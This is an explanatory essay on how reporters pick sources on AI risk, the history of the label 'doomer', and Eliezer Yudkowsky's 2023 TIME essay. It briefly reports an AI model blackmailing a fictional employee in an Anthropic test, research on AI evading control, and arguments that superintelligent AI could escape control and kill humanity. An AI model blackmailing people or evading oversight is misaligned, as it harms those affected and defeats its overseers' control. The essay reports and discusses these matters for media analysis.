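# How journalists choose sources on AI risk, and how the "AI doomer" became a stock character

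## How reporters decide what is news and whom to quote

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their makers' intentions. Some of its researchers work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others work on nearer problems, such as how to test a model before its release. People outside the field mostly learn about it from the news, where much of the commentary comes from a few types of people: the prophet of extinction, the pioneer who repents, the scornful sceptic and the insider who quits. Headline writers sometimes call the prophet a "doomer", an often dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The doomer has become a stock character, a recurring role with fixed traits that the press assigns to quite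 different people.

Sociologists who have observed newsrooms tend to attribute the news to the routines of whole organisations rather than to the prejudices of individual reporters. Reese's *Managing the symbolic arena* describes a body of American fieldwork from the 1970s that supports this explanation, notably that of Herbert Gans. If the explanation is right, a reporter on deadline with no view about AI would end up phoning much the same people as a colleague who dreads it.

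### What makes an event news

Far more happens in a day than a newspaper can print, and journalists are more likely to report events and statements that have certain properties, usually called news values. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the Oslo peace researchers Galtung and Ruge compared the journalist to someone turning a radio dial, who stops at a signal that is strong, clear, familiar enough to make sense and yet not quite expected. They derived eight factors from this comparison and added four that they thought typical of the north-western part of the world: an event is more likely to become news if it concerns elite nations, concerns elite people, seems to result from the actions of particular people, or is bad.

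Galtung and Ruge arrived at their list of news factors by reasoning, and said they had no observations of journalists at work. Their data (1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus) could test only some of the list's implications. The list is best read as a set of good guesses, which later researchers have revised.

One of Galtung and Ruge's less obvious guesses, which fits AI well, concerns frequency, the time an event needs to unfold and acquire a meaning. A daily paper picks up events that begin and end between two issues, so it reports the inauguration of a dam but not its construction. Most AI safety research moves too slowly to fit this schedule. A method for testing models may take two years and end in a modest improvement, while a resignation or an open letter is complete by the evening.

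The factors also add up. Galtung and Ruge proposed scoring an event from 0 to 12, one point per factor, and expected high-scoring events to reach print more often. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, so an accident with nobody to blame has to be more serious to make the news. Suppose the head of an AI company says the technology might end humanity. The remark is negative, concerns a vast danger, comes from an elite person, and is unexpected because that person sells the technology. A careful paper about the same danger by an unknown researcher has at most the first two of these properties.

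The most useful modern revision of the list of news values comes from two former journalists, Harcup and O'Neill (2016). In *What is news?*, they coded 711 stories that led news pages in ten British newspapers in November 2014 against the ten values they had published in 2001, then revised the list to fifteen. Six of the fifteen matter most for AI risk.

| News value | What it covers | An AI example | Stories with it, of 711 |
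|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Death, injury, defeat, loss | A scientist warns that AI could kill people on a huge scale | 442 |
| Surprise | The unexpected, the unusual, sharp contrast | An engineer denounces the product she helped to build | 345 |
| Power elite | Powerful people, institutions and corporations | A chief executive tells a parliament that his industry is dangerous | 216 |
| Magnitude | Many people, large potential impact, extreme behaviour | A forecast about every job, or every human life | 165 |
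| Conflict | Arguments, splits, fights, warfare | Two famous researchers contradict each other in public | No separate count |
| Shareability | Likely shares and comments on social media | A one-line estimate of the odds of extinction | No separate count |

The last column has gaps because Harcup and O'Neill did their counting with the older list, which treated conflict as part of bad news, and added conflict and shareability afterwards. They read only stories that editors had already picked, so their figures describe printed news, not the stories editors rejected. They concede that the coding involved judgement, although both read every story and settled their differences.

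Shareability is the vaguest of the six. To study it, Harcup and O'Neill looked at 25 of the most shared British news stories of 2014. They found entertainment in 17 of them, bad news in 14 and the power elite in only three. They took their definition from a former editor of the *Guardian* website, who spoke of "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry". People also share what they despise, as Harcup and O'Neill point out, so a prediction of doom can be widely shared without being widely believed.

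A single remark can satisfy several news values at once. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a study of German newspapers by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, opens with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling AI "more profound than electricity or fire". The speaker is powerful and the claim is sweeping. Lüders and colleagues observe that it can be read as a promise or a warning, so a headline writer can use either reading.

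Reporters also prefer events that they can present as someone's actions. Telling a story about an issue or an institution as a story about individuals is called personalisation, and Galtung and Ruge offered five explanations for it without choosing among them. Some are cultural, such as that readers identify with persons and that people in Western cultures like to see events as acts of free will. The most practical is that a story about a person needs only one interview, whereas a story about a structure needs many interviews and a good deal of data. Explaining how AI companies decide that a model is safe to release takes a reporter weeks, much longer than profiling someone who thinks they are deciding wrongly, which requires only one willing subject.

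### Whom reporters call

News values explain why an editor wants a story about AI risk better than they explain why the same few people keep appearing in it. Explaining that requires a theory of source selection, which is how reporters choose whom to call, quote and describe as an expert. The classic account is still Gans's *Deciding What's News* (1979). Gans watched journalists at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time* in the 1960s and 1970s. In a 2004 preface, he judged that the technology and the audiences had changed a great deal but the ways of choosing news had changed very little. He based this on impressions and conversations rather than a repeat of the study.

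A source has to be available before a reporter can judge whether it is suitable. Availability depends partly on geography, since reporters find more news near their bureaus, and partly on social distance. Gans saw reporters start work on a new social problem by asking their friends for the names of other friends, which made it easy to reach people of their own class and education. In AI, the same habit would probably favour researchers who live in a large city, have a press officer and have shared a panel with someone at the paper.

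Journalists then chose among the available people using six considerations. Gans thought that all six served efficiency, which meant getting the most suitable news from the fewest sources, quickly and cheaply. The first was past suitability. People who had supplied good material were likely to be called again, and in time they became regulars. Journalists also preferred sources who could supply a lot of information at once, whose facts needed little checking and who seemed honest. They leaned towards people in official positions, because an editor facing complaints could say that the claim came from an authority. Finally, sources had to be articulate, making their points concisely and, if possible, dramatically.

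These considerations affect some reporters more than others. A specialist on a beat knows many people in the field and can weigh them against each other. In Gans's account, general reporters start with little background reading and only a few angles, which too much conflicting information can ruin. They go to authoritative sources and avoid unfamiliar ones, who may complicate the story. These habits matter for AI coverage because large AI stories spread beyond the technology desk to political and general reporters.

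Lüders and colleagues argue that most journalists who write about AI lack the training, experience or time to judge technical claims themselves, so they depend on experts to explain them. According to earlier German research that Lüders and colleagues draw on, the traits that lead journalists to choose an expert include prominence, attractiveness and concise speech. That research mentions expertise itself only briefly. Lüders and colleagues suspect that knowledge should count for more when the topic is a new technology. In their own sample, scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often.

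### From the news peg to the second booking

Suppose an AI company releases a new model on a Tuesday. The release is a news peg, a fresh event that gives an editor a reason to run a story that day. The danger the story discusses may be no greater than it was on Monday. But there are always more stories than space, as Gans notes, and a peg is a quick way to choose among them.

A reporter on deadline finds sources from memory, through colleagues and in competitors' stories. The journalists Gans observed spent as much time as they could going through other news media. If a respected outlet had run a story, they took this as a sign that a peer had judged it worthwhile and that the public would care. Reporters can easily apply the same reasoning to people, and treat a researcher's recent quote in a rival paper as a kind of recommendation.

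Reporters need quotes that fit the story, which puts scientists at a disadvantage. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) remark in *Climate change and journalistic norms* that scientists speak in terms of caution and probability, which translate badly into the crisp commentary the press values. Two researchers may hold roughly the same view of AI risk, but one says that the risk depends on several assumptions nobody can yet test, while the other says that AI could kill us all. An editor will keep the second answer and usually cut the first. If both appear, readers will suppose that the researchers disagree.

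Reporters can often quote a claim without settling whether it is true. Gans found that journalists considered their duty done once they had attributed a claim to a named source. "We don't deal in facts but in attributed opinions", a magazine writer told him. When a source is wrong about a crime or a budget, events soon make the error clear, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked that way before the next deadline.

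Once a reporter has quoted a researcher, she is more likely to be called again than she was to be called the first time. The reporter has her number and knows that she answers the phone and speaks in full sentences, and other newsrooms have seen her name. Galtung and Ruge also describe continuity, the tendency of a subject that has been news to stay news for a while, even if it shrinks, because the channel for covering it is already open and the unexpected has become familiar. Each appearance also makes the researcher better known, and fame is itself a news value. These effects reinforce one another, so a small initial difference, perhaps only that one researcher was at her desk when the reporter called and another was on a train, can grow into a large difference in who represents the field.

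But journalists also get bored with sources they quote often. In 1975 the top editors of *Newsweek* hung a map of an imaginary island in their meeting room and "banished" to it any source who had appeared too often, normally for a year. Gans thought experts who keep to a single theme were especially likely to be dropped for this reason. By his account, someone who says only that AI will kill everyone should fade from the news fairly soon, unless new events keep making that person newsworthy or new outlets, whose journalists are not yet bored, take over from the old ones.

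### Five norms from climate coverage

Climate change gave researchers their best chance to study these habits in coverage of a scientific danger. Boykoff and Boykoff studied American newspapers and television news from 1988 to 2004 and found five norms in the climate coverage: personalisation, dramatisation, novelty, authority-order and balance. Dramatisation means preferring a crisis or a confrontation to a continuing condition, and novelty means that a problem already covered needs a new angle to return to the news. In their account, the first three norms influence which stories are covered and what they contain, and so influence the other two. Authority-order means consulting officials and business leaders who assure the public that somebody will restore order. Balance means giving the legitimate spokesmen of two conflicting sides roughly equal attention.

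Boykoff and Boykoff use coverage from 1990 to show these norms working together. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, distrusted forecasts of warming and resisted action on them. The National Wildlife Federation, an environmental group, started a newsletter called "Sununews", with a caricature of him wielding a chainsaw, and the *Washington Post* opened a story with it. Readers learned more about Sununu than about the political economy behind his position. The same year, ABC News reported that scientists were still debating whether warming was happening, and illustrated this with an argument between two scientists from one of its programmes. Boykoff and Boykoff call this pattern the duelling scientists. Personalisation presents the debate as a dispute between two people, balance gives them equal time, and the profession looks evenly divided to viewers. Much of their argument relies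 on such examples, so it is better evidence that these habits existed than of how much each contributed.

Four of the five apply fairly easily to AI. Authority-order fits less well because some AI business leaders are themselves giving the warnings, so a reporter who calls the authorities for reassurance may hear a warning instead.

### When balance misleads, and when it may not

Reporters can misrepresent the science when they give opposing views equal attention. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and drew a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with the cause of the warming. Of these 340, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and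 the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the rise. Another 35.29% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% presented the human contribution alone.

Boykoff and Boykoff compared news coverage of climate change with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. The coverage did not differ significantly from those findings in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year they studied from 1990 on. They connect this shift with the politics of the issue and with a small group of sceptics who had learned to reach the press. The later coverage is an example of false balance, which gives two positions equal room although the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal.

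The second half of the study is weaker. Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories on what to do about warming and counted 78.20% as balanced between cautious, voluntary steps and urgent, mandatory ones. They treated this too as a departure from scientific consensus. A blog post, Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study mixed up scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. Physics can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the case for a mandatory limit also depends on costs and on what people value. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves noted in their 2007 paper an intense debate over exactly what to do.

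False balance in the press can fade. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 17 newspaper sources in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that addressed the cause of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, under 6%, gave the two views equal weight. The comparison with 2004 is loose, since McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials and used different categories, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain much of it.

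McAllister and colleagues say they chose human-caused climate change because the relevant experts clearly agree on it, and they cite research that puts the agreement at 97%. Their method needs that kind of agreement as a standard to measure coverage against. AI researchers have no such agreement on whether AI could cause human extinction, let alone how likely that is. A story that quotes one researcher who expects catastrophe and another who calls the idea absurd might give a fringe view too much room, or it might fairly represent a divided field. Either camp can accuse the press of false balance for quoting the other, and counting the words quoted from each side can't show who is right.

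It is also less clear whose agreement would count. Lüders and colleagues distinguish between people who study how AI works, people with the skill to build it, and people who assess its ethics. A newspaper may call any of them an AI expert. Someone who has built a successful product may have no special insight into the technology's long-run future, and a philosopher who has thought about that future for twenty years may never have trained a model.

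A critic of AI coverage therefore has to separate three questions. Whether a particular model deceived its testers in a particular experiment is a matter of record, and giving equal time to a flat denial would be false balance in the ordinary sense. Whether systems of that kind will one day escape human control is a forecast on which informed people differ. What governments should do about it depends partly on values. On the second question, the more likely fault is that a reporter quotes the two most extreme people available and leaves out everyone in between, a problem that researchers studying climate coverage had less reason to look for. Both people may have serious arguments, but quoting only them gives readers a poor idea of the range of opinion and how common each view is.

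### Questions to put to a story

- Whom did the reporter choose, and what made that person easy to choose: a peg, an office, a gift for short sentences, an earlier appearance?
- How did the story describe them? Did the label tell readers what the person actually knows, has built or stands to gain?
- Who answered them, and did the answer address the same claim? Were the two people typical of a wider body of opinion or the ends of it?
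- What did the story leave out, such as the reasons behind a prediction, the people with intermediate views, or the institution in which the events took place?

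## The word "doomer": from oil forums to AI headlines

Reporters rarely have room for more than a few words describing a source on AI risk, and "doomer" is short enough to fit. People used the word in arguments about oil and the climate before they applied it widely to AI, and in those arguments it usually implied a more hopeless view than most AI "doomers" hold.

### Peak oil, a cartoon and the climate

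Barry Popik, an etymologist who collects dated quotations, found that "doomer" was very rare before 2005. It caught on that year on a message board about peak oil, the point after which world oil production falls. Many users expected the peak soon and feared for economies that run on oil. On 23 February 2005, one user sorted the board's leading contributors into optimists, moderates and doomers. The user explained that for a doomer, it was "all over for the human race".

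Within months users were arguing about the label. In March one rejected another's claim to be a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort futile would write a book and hundreds of posts. In July another wondered whether the label was a sign of dangerous optimism in the culture. A third posted in August about being a happy doomer. In September a joke definition appeared on the website Urban Dictionary, with the example "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

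People in the peak oil movement disliked the name "doomer" but couldn't entirely reject it. *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), published on the sceptical blog *Peak Oil Debunked*, warned readers against adopting doomerism as a dogma. *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (Big Gav, 2009) shared an essay by Toby Hemenway, who admitted that people in the movement "chafe at the label of doomer" although many of them had an apocalyptic bent. Hemenway noted that one geologist showed the words "war", "famine", "pestilence" and "death" during his talks. Richard Heinberg, another writer on peak oil, had defined the word fairly clearly in January 2007. He wrote that doomers saw no hope of preserving modern civilisation in any recognisable form, whereas "techno-fixers" expected a painful but successful adjustment.

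In September 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a man in his twenties with a dark woollen hat and a cigarette who had stopped trying. They had already been mocking various groups with cartoon figures whose names rhymed with "boomer". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could still prevent climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought "doomer" to a wider public. In climate arguments the word usually means somebody who has given up, and some people who expected a climate collapse took the name for themselves. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomism" because he thought it led to the same inaction as denial.

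### In and out of quotation marks

Looking back on ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Wong (2025) wrote in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, "In 2022, the doomers went mainstream practically overnight". Several early uses of the word, from 2023, come from people who were arguing about AI rather than reporting on it. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with AI safety researchers, used it in the title of *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* in March 2023. A few weeks later, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the doomers in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* and quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling their rhetoric dangerous and unethical.

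*‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023), published in *Fortune* on 7 June 2023, reported on a manifesto of almost 7,000 words by Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. Both the headline and the article put "doomer" in quotation marks, so readers could tell the word was Andreessen's. The word covered a lot in Gordon's summary, where one of the "doomer" myths was that AI might do social harm through hate speech and misinformation, a worry unrelated to extinction.

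Five weeks later the *New York Times* used the word in its own voice. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, described several weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The article also carried the headline "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism", with no quotation marks around "Doomerism". The first headline is fairer, since it at least identifies who is afraid and of what. That autumn, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the entertainment trade site TheWrap went further with *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, in which the capital letter makes the doomers look like members of a party.

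Later articles vary in whether they put "doomer" in quotation marks. An essay in Salon (2024) contrasted doomers with "AI accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, and put only the second term in quotation marks. The press also used this contrast to explain the crisis on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three weeks after the Salon essay, Fortune (2024) put both words in quotation marks and briefly defined each. A TechCrunch article that appears in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* also uses quotation marks and says that the people concerned aren't fond of the name. An NPR report, The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, uses them in the text but not in the headline. In 2025 Wong used them in neither.

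A handful of articles can't establish a trend, but these suggest that the quotation marks disappear from headlines first. That is to be expected, since headline writers have little space and readers often see only the headline.

### What people mean by it

"AI doomer" may mean only someone who thinks human extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. By that definition, much of the AI industry's leadership is made up of doomers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong 2023) called such people "the merchants of artificial intelligence", and few readers would expect the word "doomer" to include people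 who sell AI. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a *Jacobin* article of January 2024, also counted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, among AI safety advocates or doomers.

Other speakers keep the word for people who think extinction very likely, the best known of whom is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The gap between the two senses is large. In his 2023 post, Alexander collected estimates from people who all took the danger seriously. They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, through 10–20% for the researcher Paul Christiano, to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Someone who accepts Aaronson's estimate might want companies to test their models more carefully, while someone who accepts Yudkowsky's has reason to want AI development stopped, almost regardless of the consequences.

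In climate arguments, "doomer" often means someone who believes that disaster is certain and effort pointless. The word rarely has that sense in discussions of AI. Yudkowsky, for example, writes books and articles demanding that governments act, which suggests he doesn't think action is useless. But a reader who learned the word from a climate story has no way of knowing that its meaning has changed.

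Some uses fit none of these senses. In April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether he counted as a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt replied in her *Techdirt* article with six criteria: a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, has read or watched too much science fiction, wants AI stopped, believes that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and asks for money. She added a seventh from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, that doomers ignore trade-offs. She decided that Marcus didn't qualify and that Yudkowsky met all seven.

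This definition is flawed because it includes the conclusion that doomers are wrong, so nobody with a good argument for expecting catastrophe could be one. A reporter who picks up the word from a writer who uses it this way also adopts that conclusion, probably without noticing.

### The interviewees of "The AI Doc"

The label "doomer" can cover a wide range of people, as one response to a 2026 documentary shows. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in cinemas on 27 March, co-director Daniel Roher, soon to become a father, asks prominent people in AI whether this is a terrible time to have a child. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) lists Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo, Connor Leahy and Jeffrey Ladish as "AI doomer figures", together with two people Weiss-Blatt calls populists, Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

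The table compares what four of them, or their organisations, have said. The statements come from Weiss-Blatt's review, Alexander's list, the 2023 extinction statement and *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report on the safety movement's publicity work.

| Interviewee | How likely is catastrophe? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
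| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 90%, as Alexander read his views in 2023 | Shut down advanced AI development, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary |
| Connor Leahy, Conjecture and ControlAI | Does not expect humanity to survive the century, and is unsure about the decade | Pause for 20 years to build defences |
| Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research | "I think we might all die" | Study how AI can evade control, and explain the findings to policymakers and the public |
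| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | His centre ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, without giving odds | Regulate; his centre co-sponsored a California safety bill |

Yudkowsky and Leahy think catastrophe is very likely. Ladish says only "might," which is a much weaker claim. He once wanted the government to prevent the release of open models such as a successor to Meta's LLaMA, but Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that he later revised his position. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is hard to classify by the policies he favours. He complained to the *Inquirer* that many others in AI safety risked being too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

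Harris is the oddest member of the group. In the film he appears to stand between the doomers and the accelerationists. Weiss-Blatt objects that his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and that he has argued elsewhere against looking to AI for help with cancer. The grant is relevant, and it would have helped viewers to know about it. The cancer remark is weaker support for her objection. Harris said in 2023 that he would refuse a cure for his mother's cancer if it meant the world would go extinct a year later. Most people would agree, whatever they think about AI, and the remark doesn't show how likely Harris thinks that outcome is.

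Weiss-Blatt wants viewers to hear the more extreme positions that interviewees have taken in public, such as Yudkowsky's air strikes and Leahy's 20 years. This is reasonable, and it is also a good argument against the group label, because viewers who know what each person proposes don't need to be told that they are all doomers.

She also complains of false balance, objecting to a film that puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write some, but she leaves out the two decades he has spent on AI risk. The charge of false balance is also hard to prove while experts disagree so widely about extinction.

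Her criticism is stronger when it concerns particular facts. Ladish tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. A director can check a claim like this, whichever camp the speaker belongs to.

### The argument over the label

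People worried about AI have argued over the word "doomer" on the web forums where they discuss the risk. Critics of the word object most to its effect on thinking. A forecast should change when the evidence does, but calling the forecaster a doomer makes the forecast look like a personal trait or membership of a tribe, with non-doomers as the rival tribe. People defend their identities harder than their estimates, so both groups become slower to change their minds.

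The critics also object that outsiders chose the word, often as an insult, and that it recalls the dismissive "OK boomer". They add that people disagree about what it means. One critic had assumed it meant someone who put the probability of doom above 80% or so, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions.

The replies on the same forums are mostly practical. One commenter argued that people who spend millions of dollars a year on a political programme will get a name from somebody, and that it was up to them to pick a better one. "AI safety" no longer worked, because Yudkowsky and others had complained that it now covered unrelated work, and the replacement he promoted, "AI notkilleveryoneism", had not caught on. The commenter saw a choice between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and preferred the rude one. "AI pessimist", the critics' own suggestion, would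 also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, scholars who are equally scathing about AI companies and predictions of extinction. Another participant doubted that changing the vocabulary would help, since social media would make the argument tribal anyway.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has proposed replacing "doomer" with a scale. People who put the risk between 2% and 20% would be "AGI-wary", those between 20% and 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking.) These terms are clearer, but few people use them.

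The practical defence works for someone posting on social media who needs to refer to a whole cluster of beliefs. It is much weaker for a reporter, who normally writes about one person at a time and has room to say what that person believes. "Leahy, who wants a 20-year pause" is barely longer than "Leahy, an AI doomer", and it gives the reader a specific position to disagree with.

Not everyone minds the name. Some staff at AI safety organisations in Berkeley use it among themselves, without contempt, for a recognisable set of views. Others adopt it as a joke, often after an opponent has used it as an insult. In his title, Alexander accepts that he is a doomer to some degree and disputes only how much of one, which makes the word far less insulting.

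### From insult to campaign language

In 2024 the label entered the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced it. According to his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill aimed to stop people from using AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, or commit automated crime. A person can worry about all of these without expecting the end of humanity. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

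Many of the bill's opponents nevertheless treated it as the doomers' project. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt described the movement behind such proposals as top-down and heavily funded by a few billionaires from effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. The bill's opponents included prominent academics such as Li, leading Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, and investors. Few of them were accelerationists in any useful sense, although Fortune observed that the quarrel might look at first glance like an entertaining clash between doomers and accelerationists.

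*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, describes Andreessen Horowitz's public campaign against the bill as confrontational. The firm's formal letter to Wiener was polite. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his wish to protect Californians laudable, but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. A legislator can weigh those objections without deciding who is a doomer.

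The label had some effect on supporters too. In *In Support of SB 1047*, Aaronson told readers they didn't need to be "a Yudkowskyan doomer" to back the bill. This was true and consistent with his own 2% estimate, but he also conceded that a respectable supporter would want to deny being a doomer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

By 2026 organised campaigns were using the word "doomer". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that April that super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were applying it to the AI safety community in general. They accused the doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency who had since founded an AI super PAC, blamed a "Doomer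 Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. An AI safety lobby does exist, but the same report gives reason to doubt that it explains this dislike. Marketers working on AI safety had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

Some accusations were more serious. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Weiss-Blatt had made a related argument in December 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared violence from a co-founder of Stop AI. The small protest group had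 just expelled him and warned the police.

People who talk about imminent extinction should seriously consider whether such talk can push a few people towards violence. But "doomers" is too broad a word for the accusation, because it covers the protester, the group that reported him, and researchers who have never proposed anything more drastic than a safety test.

### Weiss-Blatt's case against the press

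Weiss-Blatt thinks the press has been far too kind to people who fear AI. In her 2023 *Techdirt* article, she complained that prestigious outlets were publishing scaremongering she would have expected from tabloids. Her examples were a *New York Times* essay by Harari, Harris and Aza Raskin on AI's "godlike powers" and Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* for a shutdown. She makes the argument at greater length in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which opens with a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

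Her explanation is mainly commercial. A *Guardian* journalist said in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion article on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay against a race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% of which were about positive uses of AI.

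The first two examples show that alarming stories attract readers, but they are little evidence of how many such stories editors ran. The 13% figure does measure output, but a headline that isn't positive may be about cheating in schools or lost jobs, so the figure can't show how prominent extinction was. An example from outside the newspaper business gives her commercial explanation some support. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told the audience at a training event that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment had flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

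She also thinks reporters leave out where the warnings come from. Many of the loudest come from effective altruism and the rationality movement, an overlapping community that tries to improve human reasoning and has Yudkowsky among its leading figures. A few rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have paid for much of the work, and in her view news stories rarely mention them. She asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds it. She also wants them to stop presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, stop describing it as if it had human motives, and quote more balanced sources who offer evidence.

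These requests are sensible, and they are compatible with the complaint that "doomer" belittles people. An outlet can give someone a lot of space and a slightly ridiculous label in the same article, as the *New York Times* did when it ran a long feature on Anthropic and called the company the white-hot centre of doomerism. Startling predictions are newsworthy, and the label lets an editor print them without seeming to endorse them.

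Weiss-Blatt's questions about money ought to apply to both sides, because an investor in AI companies has at least as direct an interest in the rules as a charity that wants stricter ones. She resists this, arguing that optimists build things while doomsayers try to stop them. The *Inquirer* report examined the funding of both sides. It noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn had been early investors in Anthropic as well as donors to the safety movement. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on a programme for AI safety content, and identified the companies behind the super PACs that were calling these people doomers.

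## Eliezer Yudkowsky in the press, 2023 to 2025

People who disagree about whom to call a doomer usually agree that Eliezer Yudkowsky is one. He had been warning about AI for about two decades, mostly on blogs and mailing lists, when TIME published his essay on 29 March 2023 and brought him a much wider audience. Since then, journalists have cast him as the prophet of extinction.

### The essay and the pause letter

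The essay's news peg was an open letter, released the same day, that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky declined to sign. He wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

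Yudkowsky thought a lab might build AI smarter than people without noticing. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, and that one that didn't care would have other uses for their atoms. People would lose to it about as surely as the eleventh century would lose a war with the twenty-first. He allowed that humanity could in principle survive building such a system, given careful preparation and new scientific insights, but he saw no sign of either. He described OpenAI's plan as getting a future AI to do the safety research. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure here would kill everyone. He guessed that the problem could take thirty years or more to solve, so he thought a six-month delay hardly mattered.

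Most of his proposals concerned computers. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and a system for tracking every advanced chip sold. To enforce these limits, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

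Yudkowsky also supplied personal material that reporters usually have to find themselves. He quoted an email from his partner about a little girl's lost tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking that the child wouldn't get to grow up.

### The question at the White House

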